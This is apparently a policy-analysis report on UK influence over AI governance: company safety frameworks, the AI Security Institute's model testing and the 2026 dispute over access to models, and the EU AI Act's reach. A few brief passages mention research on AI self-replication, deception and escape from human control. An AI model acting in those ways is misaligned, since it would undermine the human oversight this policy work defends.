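Britain's agenda has had most effect on conduct through the safety frameworks that AI companies write. In these documents, a company explains which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit, so the idea did not come from the UK. The UK then encouraged other leading developers to publish their policies. On 27 October seven companies did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government released its own guide to emerging safety practices the same day.

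In Seoul, the UK and South Korea turned this practice into a commitment, with sixteen companies agreeing to publish a safety framework by the French summit. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that point. If no safeguard could keep a model below it, the company would not develop or deploy that model.

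Nine of the 16 companies listed in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* were American. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Zhipu, the Chinese company, made a safety commitment at a summit where the Chinese government signed nothing. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

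The deadline seems to have prompted some of the companies to act. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is better evidence of influence than any of the declarations, because companies did something specific by a date the summit had set.

Lawmakers then took up the practice:

- The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 asks developers of the most powerful models to write a framework and submit it to the European Commission. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but signing helps them show that they comply with the AI Act.
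- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.
- New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027.

Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The EU and some American states have since given them one, but Britain has not.

The UK and South Korea share a good claim to have spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that major developers had already made this an industry practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent. It's easier to pass a law that requires what most large companies say they already do, so by getting more companies to write frameworks, the UK probably made these laws less controversial.

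The claim that Britain caused the laws is much weaker. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would already have required developers to write safety protocols. A senator introduced it in February 2024, three months before Seoul, though the governor later vetoed it. EU negotiators had also agreed to use codes of practice for general-purpose AI before Seoul. Japan had led the G7 group of rich democracies to a code of conduct for AI developers days before Bletchley, and the leaders in Seoul endorsed that code by name. Some version of the published framework would therefore quite likely have become law without Britain, though perhaps later and with more resistance from companies.

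California's SB 53 also omits the boldest part of the Seoul text. It lets each company choose its own thresholds and does not itself forbid the release of a model that crosses them.

### How the early verdicts have held up

A week after Bletchley, ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Outside opinion was more divided.

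The warmest review came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, its president at the time, Cuéllar (2023), called the result "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". He disclosed that Carnegie staff had helped with the summit, so he was partly reviewing his own organisation's work. He also credited Britain with persuading China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the plan for testing models before release, but none of them is among the ten countries the chair's statement lists. This error matters to his verdict because a testing agreement with China would have been by far the summit's most impressive result. His praise for Bengio's report, which he hoped would lead to a permanent organisation, was better justified.

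The UK government (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration a "world-first agreement", but *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw "good optics, less substance". It argued that the declaration was no advance on the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted in 2021. That criticism is fair about the declaration's commitments but less so about its subject, because getting the US and China to acknowledge catastrophic risks from frontier AI was new, even if it required nothing more of them.

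The two articles also drew opposite conclusions from President Biden's signing of an executive order on AI days before the summit. Cuéllar thought the summit had spurred the Americans on, while Lowy's article described Biden as pre-empting Britain. The dates fit both interpretations. The White House might well have hurried to avoid being upstaged, in which case Britain would have affected the order's timing but not necessarily much of its content.

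South Korea and Japan both joined the testing plan, and South Korea co-chaired the next summit with Britain, so Lowy's article went too far in calling British ideas on AI regulation irrelevant to them. But the article was right that the plan's value would depend on whether companies cooperated. Six months after Bletchley, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access to models they had promised.

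The Institute for Government, a British think tank, came closest to predicting what followed. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill thought that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones", but that British influence might already have peaked, because other countries were taking over the summits and regulation in the United States and Europe could soon replace voluntary arrangements. He thought Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included both the US and China, and advised it to settle for being an influential participant. The EU and US states did go on to regulate, and the summits passed to hosts with other priorities. The main evidence against him is the Seoul summit, where British influence was arguably greater than at Bletchley.

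### The second attempt

Britain has sought to shape the international agenda on AI as well as take part in the talks. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and leaders are due to agree his Manchester Compact at their summit. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

The compact's four guardrails mostly revive the Bletchley agenda. The ability to step in when AI goes wrong addresses the earlier concern about control. Independent checks on developers resemble the testing plan, and openness about risks resembles the Seoul commitments. The promise that AI will be a force for good is close to the fifth objective of 2023. The main addition is prompt reporting of incidents, which California law already requires.

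The reasons for urgency have changed more than the remedies. Burnham now warns of AI systems that could build their successors with little or no human involvement, a process the Prime Minister's Office calls "recursive self-improvement". He asked AISI to publish a letter he had received about the danger. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspects AI tools made possible, has made the subject more immediate for British voters. He has created a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it, and the latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services.

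All this makes frontier risk easier to raise than it was in Paris or New Delhi, but it also makes British influence harder to show. Stanciuc reported that warnings about AI had already pushed the subject up the diplomatic agenda by September 2026. If G20 leaders discuss loss of control in Manchester, they may do so because of what AI systems have been doing rather than because Britain asked them to.

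The G20 is also harder for Britain to influence than the 2023 Bletchley summit, where it chose the guests. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, none of which signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Burnham argues that Britain can be an "honest broker" because of AISI's expertise and Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China. American support is doubtful. President Trump has acknowledged some of AI's risks but has called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX". In New Delhi the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026). The US nonetheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration, released the next day. So the Trump administration is willing to endorse a multilateral text on AI, at least when the text is voluntary and contains no specific commitments.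 Burnham seems to have drawn the same lesson, since he planned to reassure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured.

China has signed three of the four main declarations, including the Bletchley one, which warned of catastrophic harm. It did not join the testing plan or sign the Seoul texts, which dealt most closely with how governments would examine models. China may therefore readily agree that humans should stay in control of AI, but it may be much less willing to let independent experts check Chinese developers. The US might accept voluntary outside checks, since it joined the testing plan in 2023, though under a different president. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it is a useful baseline. If the Manchester text only repeats that security is important and voluntary measures are welcome, Britain will have gained nothing that India did not already have.

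Critics at home complain instead that Britain wants rules for the world before it has passed its own. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer Breese consulted thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, not a ban.

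The government used to sound keener on legislation. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Burnham set out the compact ten days later, and Business Quarter noted that there was still no timetable for a bill.

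The critics of waiting have the stronger argument, at least on influence. Demands that Britain had already written into its own law would be harder to drop, and so more credible. Instead, Britain will be asking G20 members to accept incident reporting and independent checks that it has not imposed on developers at home, while the EU and California can point to laws already in force. There are still reasons to wait. Most frontier developers are American, so a British law would directly govern only part of what worries Burnham, and it might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees.

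The timetable may not hold. Burnham has conceded that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the November 2027 summit. Barker (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, that Burnham's plans could "shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office.

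## What has the AI Security Institute brought the UK, and how secure is it?

AISI has given Britain early knowledge of the most capable AI models, and AI companies and several other governments listen to Britain as a result. But companies share their unreleased models with AISI voluntarily, most of those companies are American, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to withhold access. Access returned within weeks, but it is still voluntary. Burnham's plans for the G20 rely heavily on AISI's expertise, so it matters how easily Britain could lose that expertise.

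### How testing becomes influence

AISI's first requirement is funding. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an AI package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented partly as protection against threats. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) put AISI's share at £120 million. This presumably comes from the Budget's £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, of which it would be about a quarter. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the £500 million is on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.

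AISI's funding pays for staff who could earn more elsewhere. The institute recruited from Google DeepMind's London laboratory and other leading developers. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

Companies have a reason to give government staff access to their models if those staff are good at testing them. The companies get free expert testing, and the testers may know things that the companies cannot find out for themselves. For instance, testers might know the step where amateurs usually fail when making a pathogen, and therefore which chatbot answers would be most dangerous.

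AISI gained access to companies' models slowly, and its first published results came from models that were already public. By the summer of 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to an article published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank. The article's author held a Google fellowship at the think tank, and AISI tests Google's models.

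Early access lets AISI find problems in time for companies to fix them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that, according to CEPA, would have let users develop biological weapons. CEPA's wording is probably too strong, since someone who gets past a model's safeguards has instructions but still needs a laboratory. Still, AISI's findings led OpenAI to fix all of the weaknesses.

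The next year Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release. CEPA reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety. Within a week AISI published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Other governments wanted this information and had no way to get it themselves.

Findings like these have given AISI a say in British policy. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister Narayan (2026) used an AISI figure when telling Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, has also served as the Prime Minister's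 AI adviser.

AISI's directors also wrote to Burnham, who had them publish the letter on the day he set out the Manchester Compact (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

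It is harder to find a foreign law or budget that changed because of something AISI discovered. Other governments have copied the institute, used its software and signed agreements with it. These are also signs of influence, though weaker ones.

### Institutes, software and agreements abroad

In 2024 Britain joined the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia in launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having set up institutes since then. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) attributes the spread partly to AISI's success and says that Britain often helped.

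That is plausible for many of them, but not for the American institute, which the US announced in the same week as the Bletchley summit, before AISI had produced any results. China presumably had its own reasons too.

Britain can also lose influence when others imitate it, since they defer less to its expertise once they have their own. The US now evaluates models through its Commerce Department and, since June 2026, through a classified process. AISI also has private competitors, such as METR in Berkeley, which specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour.

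The best evidence of foreign uptake is Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester has to write tasks, give the model tools, let it work and score the result. Inspect standardises this process, so one laboratory can rerun another's test without rebuilding it. AISI made Inspect open source in 2024 and released more of its testing software in June 2026.

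Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. No law or summit pledge required this, which suggests that they find it useful. But using British software doesn't necessarily mean they share British views. An institute in Tokyo can use Inspect to run its own tests and set its own limits on what is acceptable. It could also switch to other software, although switching takes more work with every test it writes for Inspect.

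Britain has made separate agreements with some of these governments. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes work in three areas:

- **Standards.** The two countries will develop compatible security standards and look for areas where common international ones are needed.
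- **Information.** They will share more about AI risks, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports.
- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and test methods.

The UK and Canada will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the parts that would tie their two institutes together most closely. Still, Canada wanted to continue after two years of working with AISI, so it presumably benefited from the first agreement.

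Canada is not simply following Britain, though. Less than a month earlier, its AI minister had brought together like-minded ministers to discuss AI safety, and Prime Minister Mark Carney had signed an international call for control of frontier models. The two governments seem to want similar things, and AISI makes Britain a useful partner.

### From safety to security

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

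The new name distanced AISI from the arguments about censorship and regulation that irritated the Trump administration. It also suited an institute whose most valuable contacts are with intelligence agencies and companies. Critics could reasonably see it as Britain changing its language to please Washington, especially so soon after Vance's speech in Paris.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) research seems to have changed less than its name. It still studies how well AI systems persuade people, and in June 2026 it published a test of whether they disclose that they are AI when users ask. It also works on how humans can oversee AI systems, which is a safety question. The new name may have helped AISI keep American goodwill, but only for another year and a half.

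### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The main events took place within about a month:

- **September:** Anthropic launches a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for a set of American organisations only. AISI does not get it.
- **22 September:** Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham meets Trump at the United Nations in New York.
- **24 September:** Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies have reviewed them.
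- **25 September:** A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg.
- **11 October:** The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

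The concern about the order of testing is fairly reasonable. If a new model can find flaws in government computers, a government will want to fix the flaws in its own before many other people have the model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that the request came amid official worries about AI and cybersecurity after a series of incidents.

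Trump's own explanation was more hostile. He had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). That objection could outlast a security review and continue for the rest of his presidency.

Anthropic complied at least in part by keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit a second model that month. This suggests that AISI did not receive Opus 5.5 either, though neither company confirmed it.

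OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it kept anything back. Kommersant, citing Politico, says the companies did not object to the request. The September reports did not name Google DeepMind, but the Telegraph included it among the companies whose models AISI could test again. Google may have received a similar request, or the Telegraph may simply have been listing the developers that work with AISI.

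Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The loss of access probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published.

Nobody in Washington has publicly explained the reversal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's account that the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), treats the reversal as a sign of a softer American position on international AI safety. Two days before the reversal became public, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents.

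The White House had asked companies to wait for American reviews, so another possible explanation is that the reviews had finished. In that case, British lobbying did not end the wait, and the next powerful model could be delayed in the same way. Lobbying and a completed review could both have contributed, but the only specific evidence for lobbying is the Telegraph's story, which portrays a British minister favourably.

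### Relying on another country's companies

AISI can get access to a model only if the company is willing to share it and the US government does not object. AISI had spent three years winning over the companies, and had done this well, but this helped little when the US government intervened, because American developers have far more to lose by defying their own government than by disappointing the British one.

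According to Bloomberg, there had also been a warning earlier in 2026, when the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Yet Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA before the dispute that its partnership with the US government was "very robust", thanks to the Five Eyes alliance. He was partly right, since the two sides repaired the relationship in weeks. But the US government can suspend access without giving a public reason, so it has kept most of the power.

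Without early access, AISI could still test models after their public release, as any other customer can, and anybody can download and run open-weight models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

That delay matters because the field moves so quickly. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every five months, as AISI found, then over four to seven months it grows by a factor of between

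$$2^{4/5} \approx 1.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{7/5} \approx 2.6$$

If AISI had only open-weight models to study, the best closed models could probably handle cyber tasks about twice as long as those any model it had tested could handle. This rough estimate may understate the gap, because the newest models have been improving faster than the trend. The loss would be greatest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which AISI could not simply buy.

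Dependence on American companies could also make a government reluctant to criticise them. So far Britain doesn't seem to have held back. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and Burnham later proposed independent checks on developers. But officials who expect to need a favour from Washington may soften their demands without outsiders knowing.

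AISI is also vulnerable because its staff hold much of its knowledge and can leave. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, appeared before MPs in October 2026 as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

MPs have also worried about close ties between the government and the companies it tests. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. The case does not involve AISI directly, but the government recruits its AI advisers and testers from the same small pool of people as the companies do.

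### Would a legal right of access help?

The most direct remedy is a law that requires developers to let AISI test their models. In *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), MPs listed the lack of such a power among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had gone further by proposing to turn AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards.

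A law would be useful when a company is reluctant to cooperate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and other developers have British offices and customers. The law could also specify what happens after a bad test result, which today depends on the company's goodwill.

It would have been much less useful in September 2026. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are beyond British jurisdiction. If Britain had demanded Mythos 5.1 while Washington told Anthropic to withhold it, Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed Washington. Britain could then only have banned the model until AISI had tested it. But Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, and banning a more widely used model would hurt the British businesses that relied on it.

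A legal duty might also make companies less cooperative. Those that now help AISI because they find its tests useful could start working through lawyers and handing over only what the law requires. This risk is real but easy to exaggerate, since banks and drug companies already work with regulators who know a great deal about them.

On balance there is a good case for a law, though mainly for reasons other than the one that prompted the current discussion. A law would give AISI more power over companies but very little over the US government.

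Ministers have not chosen how to intervene. On 23 September, the day before the Politico story, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had said that an earlier government was already drafting a bill on frontier AI.

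### Should AISI do something else as well?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make AISI less dependent on early access by giving it other work. One proposal would put it at the centre of Britain's AI assurance industry. AISI would develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool and help decide what a firm must be able to do before it tests AI in power stations or hospitals. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, would then certify the firms that qualified. British firms would win public contracts at home and could use the certificate to win private ones.

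The great attraction of this work is that it doesn't need Washington's permission. But it wouldn't replace the early knowledge of frontier models that AISI would lose, and that knowledge made foreign governments pay attention. The government learns little about what the next frontier model can do by checking an AI system that a hospital already uses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

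The proposal could also make Inspect less appealing abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect it to give British firms a "distinct advantage", partly because the firms could work with the people who improve it. But foreign institutes adopted Inspect as a shared tool, and some might reconsider if it began to look like British industrial policy.

They also see AISI as an honest broker on technical problems, since neither AI superpower created it. It could, for example, study how one country might verify that another is keeping to an AI agreement, or how to identify and trace AI agents that act on somebody's behalf. Bradley can even imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

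Britain would struggle to be a neutral broker, because AISI gets its best access from American companies and its closest government ties are with its Five Eyes partners. Those ties reassure Washington and will probably make Beijing suspicious. The White House briefly objected to AISI seeing new American models at all, so it would be unlikely to welcome AISI discussing their weaknesses with Chinese officials. Bradley also doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

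The role is more realistic in research on verification. AISI could use open-weight models to develop ways of checking compliance with an agreement, and publish the methods for both governments to inspect. Neither government would have to trust Britain very much, and no American company would have to hand over an unreleased model.

The government seems to have drawn a more cautious lesson. During the dispute, Narayan said that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Better defences would protect Britain from dangerous models whether or not AISI had seen them first, but they would do little to make other governments follow Britain's lead.

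## Did companies outside Europe change their conduct because of the AI Act?

Some did, mainly by changing what they document and report to the EU. There is much less evidence that the AI Act has changed how companies build or test AI for customers elsewhere, partly because the largest developers were already doing much of what it requires. The strictest rules, on high-risk uses such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can judge their effect yet.

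Britain has to ask companies for access to their models, but the EU's power over market access lets it demand this by law from any company that sells there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts this legal reach as one kind of "Brussels effect", but distinguishes it from changes that companies make for other reasons. An American company that follows the Act only in Germany is obeying the law there. For a de facto Brussels effect, the Act must also cause the company to change what it does for customers outside the EU.

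### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung predicted which parts of the Commission's draft of the Act companies would apply worldwide. They expected this to vary a lot, even among high-risk systems, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

| Part of the Act | Would companies apply it worldwide? | Main reason | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in medical devices, machinery and toys** | Likely | Makers of medical devices, for instance, tend to sell one product everywhere | August 2028 |
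| **Hiring and managing workers** | Plausible | Compliance might reassure customers, but labour markets differ | December 2027 |
| **Credit scoring, policing, public benefits** | Unlikely | Suppliers and rules are mostly national or regional | December 2027 |
| **General-purpose models** | Likely for some | Changes made during training are expensive to duplicate | August 2025 |
| **Telling people that they are dealing with AI** | Possible, but weak | Cheap to do everywhere, and cheap to confine to Europe | August 2026 |
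| **Banned uses** | Mostly unlikely | Companies would just not sell the product in Europe | February 2025 |

They also expected companies to apply some of the requirements for a single high-risk system outside Europe more readily than others. One study for the Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Once a company has paid most of that for its European business, it saves little by managing risks differently elsewhere. The same is true of technical documentation, which customers outside Europe may also find useful.

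The rules on training data could have the opposite effect. If the data has to represent the people the system is used on, a company may need European data for Europe and different data for Brazil. It would then have two versions to maintain anyway, and less reason to apply the other EU rules to both.

A notice on a chatbot is the easiest requirement to confine to Europe, because a website can check where a visitor is and show the notice only to visitors in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would show it to everyone only if customers came to see it as a sign of honesty. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected a limited Brussels effect overall but was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that these notices would spread.

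The early evidence on labelling is ambiguous. By August 2026 more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). OpenAI uses a digital record of a file's origin and an invisible watermark, and has extended them to audio. Companies will probably apply such marks worldwide, since someone can make a picture in Texas and post it in Paris. But OpenAI was already attaching origin records to images in early 2024, before the Act was in force. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, so it is too early to look for a wider change.

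### How many companies cite the Act?

The most striking figure in favour of a Brussels effect comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's July 2026 analysis of what 2,973 companies disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of the companies that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called this a Brussels effect, though one that was "not yet broad-based".

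The 47% represents fewer than a hundred companies:

- About 13% of the sample, or 386 companies, said they followed any formal AI framework.
- Of those, 53%, or about 205, cited the AI Act.
- Of those, 47%, or about 96, were based outside the EU.

So about 7% of the sample cited the Act, and only about 3% did so from outside the EU.

At least 77% of the companies in the sample are outside the EU. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), an earlier report on the same project, counted 676 companies in Europe outside the UK, and some of those are presumably Swiss or Norwegian. If location made no difference, at least 77% of the companies citing the Act would also be outside the EU, but 47% are. At least 16% of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others.

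The companies outside the EU that cite the Act are concentrated in a few places and industries. About 34 of them (35%) are American, and just over half of those are in information technology. One in five American IT companies in the sample cites the Act. Asia has the most companies in the sample, 1,279, but only about 27 of them cite the Act.

The foundation takes this pattern as a sign that companies align with the Act where they have most to gain in the European market. That is plausible, but the pattern would look much the same if they were only complying with the law in Europe. The Act binds companies based outside the EU if they supply AI there. Hajdari's article wrongly suggests otherwise at first, but later explains this. According to *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), American companies are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU. Many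 of the 96 probably cite the Act because it applies to them.

### Why citing a law isn't the same as changing conduct

The foundation's method is a reasonable way to find out what companies say. It used a language model to search their annual reports, policies and web pages, and recorded an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

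But a company can mention the Act in its annual report without doing anything differently. It may want to reassure investors, or its lawyers may list every law that could apply. The study covers only one point in time, so it can't distinguish a company that introduced human oversight because of the Act from one that already had it.

Practice appears to lag behind policy. About 44% of companies in the sample reported having an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 12.4% reported a policy for human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% a formal register of their AI models. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act are more likely than the EU companies to have a strategy and board-level oversight, but many of them are large technology companies that would probably do well on those measures without the Act.

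Citations could understate the Act's influence as well as overstate it. Most EU companies in the sample don't cite the Act, even though it applies where they are based, and many of them will presumably comply when its main duties take effect.

It would be more useful to know what companies offer customers outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The study found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. This is much better evidence of a Brussels effect than a line in an annual report, because EU law required those rights only for people in Europe.

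### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are easier to assess, because they have applied since August 2025 and the strictest ones fall on a few well-known companies. The Code of Practice gives those companies a way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of its three chapters, transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety chapter is only for providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Jackson (2025), in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples of such models.

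A company that follows the safety chapter has to:

1. write a framework for managing severe risks and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
2. assess whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, escape human control, or manipulate people on a large scale;
3. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand, and hold the model back if it isn't;
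4. protect the model from theft;
5. send the AI Office a report on the model, usually with results from independent evaluators;
6. monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission now lists 21 that signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others are much smaller, so the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them.

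Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it restricted innovation. No Chinese company is on the list of signatories, although Zhipu had made a similar safety commitment in Seoul.

The signatures on the EU code of practice are better evidence of the EU's market power than of its ability to persuade, because companies had a good reason to sign besides agreeing with the code. They expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That goes too far, since Meta refused and stayed in the European market, though it still has to meet the same legal duties by other means.

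### Do the Code's practices apply worldwide, and are they new?

Much of the safety chapter is hard to confine to Europe, because a developer usually trains one model and offers it in many countries. If tests show that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer is unlikely to fix this for users in France but not for users in Canada. Protection from theft can't be limited to Europe either, because a thief who copies the model in California has the same model that Europeans use. Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore probably right that rules for general-purpose models would affect products elsewhere, provided the rules led companies to do something new.

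The companies had mostly started writing safety frameworks before the AI Act's Code of Practice came out. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's framework and those that met the Seoul deadline also came before the Code.

The EU might still deserve some credit, because companies could anticipate the Act. Its negotiators had agreed on duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, and drafts of the Code were circulating by the end of 2024. A company writing a framework in early 2025 had good reason to take them into account. But the Seoul deadline explains the timing better, and Meta published a framework while opposing the Code. California's law now requires frameworks too, so the EU isn't solely responsible for companies keeping theirs.

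Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its work matched the Code. OpenAI had not necessarily changed anything to match it. According to 高, the foundations of its approach include tests before release, "system cards" that report the results, and a published specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI had all of these by mid-2024.

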